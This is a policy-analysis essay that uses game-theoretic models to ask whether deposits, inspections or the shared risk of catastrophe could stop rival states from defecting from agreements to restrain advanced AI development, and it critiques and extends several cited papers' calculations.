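Pimpale (2026) accepts in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike is extremely demanding. The attacker would have to prevent the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. But Pimpale thinks such a strike is physically possible and has been out of reach because of its cost.

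Satellites with radar and lasers, for example, might spot submarines, which underwater drones could then follow. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop any missiles that were still launched. Accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The country with the best AI could then build all this faster than its rivals could respond.

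The numbers do not fully support this conclusion. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. AI then cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, which gives the defender the advantage. The tenfold fall in the forecast would only make the two costs equal, though a much richer country could still outspend its rival.

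Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up about half of spending at one and 70% at the other. If AI made all of that work free, the companies' costs would fall to about 30% to 50% of their current level. The rest would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects some savings there, since a navigation sensor that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

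Winter-Levy thinks a lot depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Those states would notice a rival filling the oceans with sensors or putting thousands of interceptors into orbit, and would have time to respond. They might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. For parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, though the navy never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike.

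### How long do leads last now?

Leads in AI currently seem short. In the Perry World House collection, Brundage observed in 2025 that companies' decisions about developing and releasing AI were changing the competitive balance over weeks and months rather than years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention as a possible reason that extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. More efficient algorithms could change that, especially if AI itself discovers them.

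The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, which is not much at today's pace. But if AI made research ten times faster, a lead of a few months would equal years of progress at the current rate.

Scores on public tests could miss a larger lead. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, and they can use these for their own research. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and it did not launch a model of the same class for general use until June. During those two months, a ranking of generally available models would have understated Anthropic's position. Since its competitors also hold models back, the hidden gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. Test scores are also a poor guide to who has the most chips to run these models, or who is quickest to put them to military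 use.

Today's leads are short partly because everybody is racing. Under an agreement, the parties that complied would hold back while a defector kept going. The defector's lead would grow until the others detected the breach and responded, so if it could keep its project secret for long enough, it could end up much further ahead than anyone in the current race.

### Belief and duration

Governments decide whether to defect based on what they believe about the prize. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Restraining a government that believes this will take just as large a deposit even if the belief is false.

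The same belief frightens rivals. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. But they think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is more evidence.

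Technical doubts about a decisive advantage are not very reassuring unless leaders share them. Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, whoever is winning. Leaders who are unsure whether AGI threatens deterrence may prepare as if it does.

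If leaders expected a smaller prize, they could become more willing to hold back. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's initial table, each side gets 3 if both show restraint, and a side that races alone gets 4. After considering how hard a decisive advantage would be to achieve, they lower the 4 to 3, so a side no longer gains by racing alone. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the table can't be used to judge whether the real prize is small enough to remove that gain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a scale on which 0 means the winner gets no advantage and 1 means the winner takes all. In their model, a lower value widens the range of conditions under which both sides would rather pause.

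The prize is also worth less if it is temporary. For a government that discounts the future at 5% a year, an advantage worth 100 a year is worth 2,000 today if it lasts forever. If rivals catch up after five years, it is worth about 433, so a much smaller deposit could outweigh it.

The United States had such a temporary advantage after 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Winter-Levy explains that American leaders did not want another war and doubted that the public would tolerate a first strike. A government with a similar lead in AI might choose differently and use it to stop rivals from ever catching up.

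## How large would a deposit have to be?

Nobody knows how large the prize is, but one can calculate the deposit each possible prize would require. Under Patell and Guest's rule, a party must stand to lose at least as much as it would gain from dominance. The rule fits a party that is sure to win. A real defector might lose the race or build an AI that nobody can control, and either risk makes defection less tempting. Models that include these risks still produce very different estimates, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what a party can expect if it holds back.

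### The odds of winning

In *Part III* of a series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement to restrain AI. The guarantees are a kind of chip lock, in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip could prove to outsiders what the chip has done or refuse to run forbidden work. Each power can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other side discovers a breach, it abandons the agreement too, and an open race begins.

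In the model, the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or AI that escapes human control. *U*(W) is the value of winning, so *U*(W) = 2 means that a government values dominance twice as much as the agreement. *P*(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. *P*(W|D) is the chance that the first side to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

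*P*(W|D) depends mostly on the head start. If inspectors notice a breach almost at once, two evenly matched sides have about the same chance of winning, and *P*(W|D) is close to 0.5. The longer the breach stays hidden, the closer it gets to 1. Multiplying the three quantities gives the average value of defecting, and the agreement is stable when this is less than the agreement is worth:

*U*(W) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(W|D) < 1

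In Aarne and Petrie's main example, *U*(W) is 1.5 and *P*(doom) is 0.1. The agreement is then stable as long as a defecting government's chance of winning stays below 0.74. They think inspections could probably be fast enough to keep it below that level.

Aarne and Petrie base the 10% on the same 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite. The median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume a higher figure because the respondents could take into account that countries might cooperate, and probably left out lesser disasters such as a war between great powers.

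The figure of 1.5 is harder to defend. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would put *U*(W) between 2 and 10, because owning all the world's resources would be worth twice as much as owning half of them under the agreement, and ten times as much as owning a tenth. A government that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put *U*(W) near 1. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise and acknowledge that their result is quite sensitive to it. At *U*(W) = 2, the defector's chance of winning must stay below 0.56. At *U*(W) = 10, it must stay below 0.11. No inspection system could guarantee that between equals, since even instant detection leaves the defector with about a 50% chance of winning.

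So the reassuring result applies to governments that want dominance only a little more than a fair settlement, but escrow is most needed to restrain governments that want dominance much more.

A side that is already ahead is also harder to keep in the agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning, defecting in the main example is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. *P*(doom) would have to be about 17% to remove that advantage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the side behind could offer concessions to raise the agreement's value to the leader above 1.

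The report also contains a slip that matters for large prizes. If the danger is great enough, an agreement should be stable whatever the head start, because even a certain winner would not want to run the risk. Aarne and Petrie print the condition for this as *P*(doom) > 1/*U*(W). But a certain winner has *P*(W|D) = 1, and putting that into their own inequality gives:

*P*(doom) > 1 − 1/*U*(W)

The two conditions agree only when *U*(W) is 2. At 1.5, the printed condition requires a 67% chance of catastrophe when 33% is enough. At 10, the printed threshold is too low, which is a more serious error. The agreement would count as safe at any risk above 10%, but the correct figure is 90%. With a 20% risk, for instance, a government certain of winning would expect 8 from defecting and 1 from complying. The error does not affect the inequality itself or the 0.74.

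Even the corrected condition probably overstates how stable agreements are. As Aarne and Petrie point out, a defector with an overwhelming lead could slow down and use part of that lead to make its AI safer, which would lower *P*(doom) enough to make defection worthwhile.

### Adding a deposit

Aarne and Petrie's model has no deposit, so the figures below are an illustrative extension of it and are not theirs. If *P*(doom) stays at 0.1 and detection is fast enough to leave a defector with an even chance of winning, defection is worth 0.45 × *U*(W). Without a deposit, the agreement is then stable up to a *U*(W) of 2.22. The next calculation assumes that each side deposits something worth 1 to it, as much as the whole agreement. No government could deposit that much, so the result is an upper limit.

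How much the deposit helps depends on whose payoff falls when it is confiscated. In the model, a country that loses the race or suffers a catastrophe ends up with nothing, whether or not it forfeits its deposit. Confiscation therefore reduces only the winner's payoff, from *U*(W) to *U*(W) − 1, which raises the limit from 2.22 to 3.22.

A defector might instead mind the loss whatever happens later, for example because the custodian seizes the deposit years before anyone wins. In that case defection is worth 0.45 × *U*(W) − 1, and the limit rises to 4.44. But if a winner can take the deposit back by force, and a loser has nothing left to miss, nobody feels the loss and the limit falls back to 2.22. (It would be 3.44 if losers did mind.)

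| Effect of a deposit worth as much as the agreement | Highest *U*(W) at which the agreement is stable |
|---|---|
| No deposit | 2.22 |
| Only a winner feels the loss | 3.22 |
| The defector feels the loss whatever happens | 4.44 |
| A winner takes the deposit back, and a loser feels nothing | 2.22 |

Staking everything therefore at most doubles the value of winning that an agreement can withstand. For a government with a *U*(W) of 10, the deposit would have to be worth 3.5 times as much as the agreement if the defector always felt the loss, and 7.8 times as much if it felt the loss only when it won.

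Smaller deposits can still stabilize an agreement that is nearly stable. For a government with a *U*(W) of 2.5, a deposit worth between an eighth and a little over a quarter of the agreement's value would be enough. A country the size of the United States or China has that much, though it would still be an enormous sum.

Faster detection may be cheaper than a deposit. Suppose a defector has a 60% chance of winning and the agreement is stable as long as *U*(W) is no higher than 1.85. A deposit worth 5% of the agreement would raise that limit to 1.94 at most. Inspections that cut the defector's chance of winning to 55% would raise it to 2.02.

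One simplification in the model overstates how well both escrow and agreements would work. The model values losing to human rivals and being destroyed by AI equally, at 0, but Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to human rivals. If losing were worth 0.3, a failed gamble would be less bad, and the limit without a deposit would fall from 2.22 to 1.92.

### What inspectors can do for a deposit

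The defector's chance of winning depends on inspection, which a single figure does not show. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two countries and calculates how good inspections must be to remove the incentive to cheat. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes work gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0, as in an open race. Cheating therefore brings no gain on average if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and no evidence supports the values the example assigns to survival and control of AI.

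Inspectors have less time to catch a secret project that starts later in the pause. Both countries keep installing chips while their research is paused, so a later project moves faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. Inspections with a 32% chance of catching the project within 12 months have only a 17% chance of catching it within 5.7 months.

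Gan considers paying for more inspections, but after about 19 months the inspections needed would cost more than either country gains from the pause. A deposit, which the paper does not model, could help after that point. If a country forfeited its deposit when it was caught cheating in time, no deposit would be needed at the start. After two years, with the original inspections still in place, the deposit would have to be worth about 2.0, most of the 2.5 that the pause brings before the cost of inspections. So a deposit could prolong such an agreement, but it would have to grow even though neither side's AI had improved.

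The deposit must be much larger if a defector keeps its gain after being caught. Suppose the payoffs are the same except that the value of successful cheating rises tenfold, from 3.2 to 32, and inspectors have an 80% chance of catching the defector. If the defector forfeits the deposit but keeps its gain, as in Becker's condition, the deposit must be worth about 37. If being caught in time also means losing the gain and returning to an open race, a deposit of about 6 is enough. In that second case, hardly any deposit would be needed if the chance of being caught in time were 95%.

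That is encouraging, but 6 is still more than twice what the pause is worth, and the calculation ignores false alarms.

### A race in which the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, explicitly proposes escrow and derives its size. Under the usual theory of investment, firms should wait when a project is irreversible and might fail badly. Tan argues that this conclusion can fail in a race to deploy AGI.

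Two sides each decide when to deploy. AGI is worth *V* to whichever side deploys it first and nothing to the other, and deploying it costs *I*. With probability π, the AI does what its makers intend. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side *D*, no matter which of them deployed it. (*D* is the damage here, not the deposit.) More time for safety research increases π, but waiting also lets the rival go first. On average, the two sides can expect:

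Going first: π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

Going second: −(1 − π) × *D*

A side prefers going first to going second when *V* is greater than *I*/π, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. It expects to gain from deploying, after allowing for the danger, only when *V* exceeds the survival threshold:

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

A planner who cared about both sides would count the damage twice, because a catastrophe hits both of them. That gives the social threshold:

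(*I* + 2 × (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe would cost each side 100, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. The preemption threshold is then 1.25, the survival threshold 26.25 and the social threshold 51.25. If AGI is worth 10, the side that goes first can expect 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the side that goes second can expect −20. Both would do better if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region".

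The expected damage of 20 is the same for both sides, so it drops out when a side compares going first with going second. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If a catastrophe cost each side 1,000 instead of 100, the survival threshold would rise to 251.25, but the preemption threshold would stay at 1.25. A worse disaster would only widen the range in which both sides rush into a losing bet. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan observes that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. A state might build one if it thought the only alternative was certain defeat.

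The comparison assumes that if one side waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI, which is what an agreement is meant to prevent.

The deposit would have to be larger if a side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 70%. It now loses 30 on average by going second, so it gains an extra 10 by going first. It would deploy even an AI that was worth nothing to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium", and a deposit would have to outweigh that as well as the prize.

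### Twice the damage

Tan imagines a regulator that requires the deployer to place capital with an independent custodian beforehand. The deployer gets it back if the deployment is safe. (Two governments would have to agree on the custodian and the rules themselves.) Only the side that goes first risks this deposit, so unlike the damage it does not cancel out. If *K* is the deposit, Tan's formula for going first becomes:

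π × *V* − (1 − π) × (*D* + *K*) − *I*

The preemption threshold rises to (*I* + (1 − π) × *K*)/π. It reaches the social threshold when *K* equals 2*D*, which is 200 in the example. The deposit has to equal the damage to both sides, not just the other side's 100, because the deployer expects to suffer its own half whichever side goes first.

The formula does not match the rule that Tan describes in words. Under that rule, a side forfeits its deposit if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This makes sense because nobody would be left to collect the deposit after an existential catastrophe. But the formula multiplies the deposit by 1 − π, so the deployer loses it only if the AI turns out to be misaligned (not doing what its makers intend), which happens one time in five in the example.

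A deposit of 40 that the deployer is sure to forfeit for any uncertified deployment has the same average effect as a one-in-five chance of losing 200. The preemption threshold is again (1 + 40)/0.8 = 51.25. The general rule is then 2 × (1 − π) × *D* instead of 2*D*.

This difference affects whether the proposal is feasible. Tan concedes that a deposit of 2*D* is impossible in practice, because twice the cost of global ruin would exceed the balance sheet of any company or government. If everything each side has is worth 100, neither can deposit 200, but each could in principle afford 40, though that would still be enormous. Under the rule in the text, the concession therefore looks too pessimistic as long as AI is fairly likely to be safe.

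### A prize of 1,000

Neither deposit would stop a side that expected AGI to be worth 1,000. Going first would bring it 799 more than going second, after the cost of deployment. To stop it, a deposit would have to be worth at least 799 if the side was sure to forfeit it, or 3,995 if the side would forfeit it only when the AI proved misaligned.

| When the deployer forfeits the deposit | Deposit that reaches the social threshold | Deposit that stops a prize of 1,000 |
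|---|---|---|
| For any uncertified deployment | 40 | 799 |
| Only if the AI is misaligned | 200 | 3,995 |

If 100 is again everything a side has, the prize is ten times that and the smaller deposit is almost eight times that. In the extension of Aarne and Petrie's model, a comparable prize required a deposit of 3.5 to 7.8 times what the agreement was worth. Tan's figure is at the top of this range partly because the side that goes first is certain to win if its AI is safe. Under either model, the deposit is several times what anyone could hand over.

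Tan's rule was never meant to prevent deployment when the prize is this large. A prize of 1,000 is far above the social threshold of 51.25, so the planner in the model would want somebody to deploy. That makes sense if the 1,000 is new wealth, such as cures and cheaper goods, but much less sense if the winner takes part of it from the loser. Suppose half of the winner's 1,000 comes at the loser's expense. A side that went second would then lose another 400 on average. The deposit would have to offset that loss as well as the appeal of the prize, so if forfeiture were certain, it would have to rise from 799 to 1,199.

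Safer AI would make the problem harder. If the chance that the AI is safe rose from 80% to 95%, a prize of 1,000 would require a deposit of 949 if the deployer forfeited it for any uncertified deployment, but 18,980 if the deployer forfeited it only for misaligned AI, because the deployer would then lose it only 5% of the time. Penalizing only misaligned AI is reasonable for a scheme intended to prevent accidents, since safer AI needs less policing, but it gives no protection against a winner whose AI reliably does whatever its owner wants.

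Returning the deposit in exchange for a safety certificate has the same weakness, because a side that obtained one could still dominate its rival. An agreement to prevent dominance would need a different trigger for forfeiture, such as building a forbidden system or using it against another country, and the deposit would have to match the gain from doing so.

A deposit can be useful even if it is smaller than Tan's ideal. In the example, a deposit of 10 that a side forfeits for any uncertified deployment raises the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 13.75, so a side that expected AGI to be worth 10 would no longer deploy it. Tan thinks the rule is most useful for disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, because the damage is finite and a regulator could set a realistic deposit. This seems the strongest case for the proposal, though it concerns careless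 deployment more than a bid for dominance.

Tan largely agrees with the sceptics that no deposit can outweigh a winner-take-all prize. If the loser of the race gives up its strategic independence, forfeiting the deposit becomes "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance". Tan therefore wants to combine deposits with an arrangement for sharing the prize.

The danger of catastrophe does little to deter defection in this example. Even if holding back would prevent the catastrophe altogether, instead of leaving the rival to cause it, the expected damage of 20 would reduce the deposit needed to outweigh a prize of 1,000 only from 799 to 779. If a catastrophe did 5,000 in damage to each side instead of 100, the expected damage would be 1,000, and no deposit would be needed.

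## Does the shared risk of catastrophe deter where a penalty cannot?

A race that ended in a great-power war or an uncontrollable AI would ruin the racers along with everyone else. That danger is like a penalty that nobody has to post beforehand or collect afterwards, and it could be far larger than any deposit. In Tan's model, however, it deters nobody, because the expected damage is the same whether a side deploys first or second.

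Specialists disagree about whether the shared risk of catastrophe can deter defection where a penalty cannot. At an October 2026 workshop on whether to let AI systems design their own successors, some participants called the choice a Prisoners' Dilemma and others objected, as Conitzer recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). In a Prisoners' Dilemma, a side wants to defect even when it is certain that its rival will keep the agreement, so only a penalty or a lock can stop it. The alternative is a coordination game, in which each side prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so the two sides mainly need confidence in each other.

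### When danger changes the game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when danger turns the first game into the second. Two countries each choose between developing AGI cautiously and accelerating, which means putting less effort into safety. One of them is certain to get AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of disasters such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war.

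A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. On average this gains it (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). The countries are in a Prisoners' Dilemma when that gain exceeds the danger:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

When the gain is smaller than *c*, they are in a coordination game.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so that accelerating alone gains a country 24. Its average payoffs are then:

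| | Danger of 10 | Danger of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| It is cautious and its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

With a danger of 10, the country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. With a danger of 40, it does better by copying its rival, so mutual caution and an open race are then both stable.

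A winner-take-all prize makes the condition for a coordination game much harder to meet. If *A* is 1,000 and *B* is 0, a country gains 300 by accelerating alone, so the danger would have to be greater than 300.

### Why the danger can still drop out

The same table contains Tan's result. Once its rival accelerates, a country gets 24 more by accelerating too, whether the danger is 10 or 40.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* addresses the apparent conflict. Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race. Tan describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will deploy. Under an agreement that holds, nobody takes the dangerous step. A country that breaks the agreement creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so the danger matters again to its decision.

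What matters is therefore how confident a country is that its rival will keep the agreement. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how much confidence it needs, but the answer follows from their payoffs. If *q* is the chance that the rival stays cautious, a country does better to stay cautious when:

*q* > (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) / *c*

With a danger of 40, the country in the example must be at least 60% confident that its rival will keep the agreement. With a danger of 240, 10% is enough. Below 24, even complete confidence is not enough. A greater danger makes it easier for a country to keep an agreement with a rival it only partly trusts, but it gives neither side any evidence that the other will keep its word.

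This limits Tan's claim about "warning shots", meaning AI disasters that people survive. Tan expects them to do little to slow a race, which seems right for two sides already committed to racing. But if two sides have an agreement or are negotiating one, a disaster that convinced both that the danger was greater than they had thought would reduce the confidence each needed.

Abraham and colleagues assume for simplicity that a second racer adds no danger. This assumption is why the danger gives a country no reason to hold back once its rival is racing. If a second accelerating country in the example added more than 24 to the danger, each country would stay cautious even against a racing rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an intermediate case in which each AI company's speed adds some danger. A company then has some reason to slow down while others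 race, but too little, because it ignores the harm to its competitors.

A deposit could make up for some of the missing trust. The RAND model has no deposits, but suppose a country forfeits one worth *K* whenever it accelerates. It loses *K* only through its own choice, so *K* counts in its decision whatever its rival does. In the example, the country stays cautious when *q* × *c* + *K* is more than 24. If the danger *c* is 40, a deposit of 12 halves the confidence *q* it needs, from 60% to 30%.

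The same holds for a much larger prize. With a prize of 1,000 and a danger of 400, a country must be 75% confident in its rival. A deposit of 100 would lower that to 50%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that forfeiture is certain and that losing the deposit would still matter to the winner. Under these assumptions, a deposit worth a tenth of the prize could be useful if both sides feared the race itself.

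### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion by starting from the beliefs of people who want to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. An AI able to defeat any army would be a mortal threat if it escaped control. The very rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to make the AI safe. Rivals who saw it coming might attack. Even an AI that stayed under control could let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own government. (Leaders who expect to be those people may not count this as a cost.)

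Katzke and Futerman call the result a "trust dilemma", a coordination game like the one in the RAND report. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. They conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

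The 11% depends on payoffs in which a race destroys nine-tenths of the value of cooperation. In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same. A state that cares only about survival will hold back only if the chance that its rival builds is lower than the risk of building.

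Katzke and Futerman also doubt that states could solve the problem with commitments, because nothing they could realistically pledge would outweigh their survival. They have in mind a commitment strong enough to make a state hold back even if its rival races, which escrow probably cannot provide. But a smaller deposit can still help by reducing how much each side must trust the other.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the condition in terms that are easier to argue about. In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI. Here, if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and both get 0. A side that builds alone gains *W*, unless it loses control of its AI, which has probability *p* and costs both sides *D*. Building alone is a losing bet when:

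*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10% is enough to deter. If it is 99 times as bad, a risk above 1% is enough. The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that the risk would have to be "well north of 50%". That is true only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this condition, because nobody loses if both sides pause, but it matters as soon as one side doubts the other. With a 20% risk of a catastrophe 9 times as bad as winning is good, the essay's payoffs imply that a side must be at least 44% sure its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice, if losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, the side must be at least 71% sure. In the essay's main case, a side that puts the risk at exactly 10% would have to be certain that its rival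 will pause. So the fear of losing can still wreck an agreement that both sides would prefer to keep.

### When one side is ahead

Because real rivals are seldom equal, Roussel and colleagues include a capability gap, which makes the leader more likely to win. Each country races or pauses, and the first to get superintelligence safely receives a payoff of 1. The loser's payoff depends on the winner's advantage and is zero if the winner takes all. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case each country loses *C*. The last variable is technological uncertainty, which reduces how much a lead or racing affects who wins.

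The 15% is a judgement based on surveys, including the 2023 survey in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues call the cautious option a moratorium, but in their formulas, if both countries pause, one of them still safely wins the full prize. The model therefore describes a careful race better than a halt.

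These variables put the countries in one of four situations. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", they are in a coordination game. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the values of *C* that produce each situation in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty. A *C* of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

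| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Only the laggard races | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

Near-equal rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners. At even odds, a country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A leader with an 88% chance can raise it only to 97%, which is hardly worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. So two equal rivals who distrust each other may both race even when a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as winning is good.

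But exact equality also has an advantage, because two equals can agree to pause once *C* reaches 1.6, whereas a country that has fallen behind will join only if it fears catastrophe more. With *C* at 2.5, equals could keep an agreement, but a leader with a 73% chance of winning and its rival would both race. The hardest case in this model is therefore a moderate lead, large enough to make the laggard desperate but too small for the leader to feel safe.

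There is some experimental evidence that competitors who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Governments may behave differently from people playing a game.

The danger deters better when the prize is smaller. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal rivals can agree to pause once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6, and they will pause without any trust at 5.9 instead of 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the original thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Anyone who thinks extinction is several times as bad as dominance is good would place two equal rivals in the "Trust" range, where an agreement could work but might not.

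### Who might race anyway?

All these conditions depend on what leaders believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think leaders are becoming more worried, citing opinion polls, warnings from prominent researchers and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But a government can sign a declaration without being willing to give up a lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. One reason, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. The paper therefore treats the race as a Prisoners' Dilemma.

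The party that worries least about catastrophe is the hardest to deter. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger in the same way. Suppose instead that one puts the risk at 30% and the other at 5%, and that both consider a catastrophe 9 times as bad as winning is good. In the LessWrong essay's model, the first would keep an agreement with a rival it trusted, but the second would build even if it were certain the first would pause, because it would expect building to gain it about half the value of winning. A deposit worth more than that would deter it as long as it trusted its rival. If it saw no risk at all, the deposit would have to be about twice as large.

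Leaders may also value winning more than these examples assume. One reader of the essay commented that superintelligence might save a decision-maker from dying of old age, which could make a large risk seem worth taking.

Tan's "saviour premium", the urge to deploy before a more careless rival does, can also weaken an agreement that both sides are still keeping. Suppose the rival's AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that thought its own AI was equally dangerous would need to be only 26% sure that its rival would pause in order to keep the agreement itself. If it thought its own AI was half as dangerous, it would need to be 74% sure, because building would seem less reckless and letting the rival build would seem worse. Both governments could believe that their own AI was the safer one, although at least one of them would be wrong.

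Aarne and Petrie saw that a defector with a long lead might slow down near the end and spend the time on safety, which could justify its confidence. Gan's paper illustrates how much this could matter with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a regime of safety reviews, which Gan represents as a one-year pause, lowers this to 40%. At 75%, building alone makes sense only if winning is more than three times as good as a catastrophe is bad. At 40%, it makes sense even if winning is only 70% as good. These figures are the scenario's assumptions, not measurements, but it is hard to dispute that time spent on safety would lower the risk. The risk of catastrophe may therefore fail to deter a defector with a long lead, even if it deters one in a hurry.

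Katzke and Futerman reply that few racers will have time to spare for safety. A racer whose rivals are close behind has none, and rivals who know they are far behind have a reason to attack. A defector would therefore need a long lead that its rivals did not notice or could do nothing about.

### If the rival finds out in time

So far each side has chosen only once. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives before the next round. In one version, a country that accelerates gets an advantage for one round before its rival notices. Both then accelerate permanently. The rival's threat to accelerate is believable because that is its best reply to an opponent that is accelerating.

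Defection then looks much less attractive. The defector's better odds help it only if AGI arrives during that one round, but its breach starts a dangerous race that lasts until somebody wins. Ignoring what the countries earn from AI in the meantime, mutual caution is stable when the danger exceeds the gain from accelerating multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds. The gain in the earlier example was 24, so if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, any danger above 2.4 is enough.

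The shared danger can deter defection even when the prize is 1,000 and accelerating alone gains a country 300. Suppose AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each month. If the rival responds within a month, a danger of 6 is enough to deter defection. If it takes ten months, the danger must be about 55. Deterrence becomes harder as AGI gets closer. With a 50% chance of arrival each month, the danger must be 150 even if the rival responds within a month.

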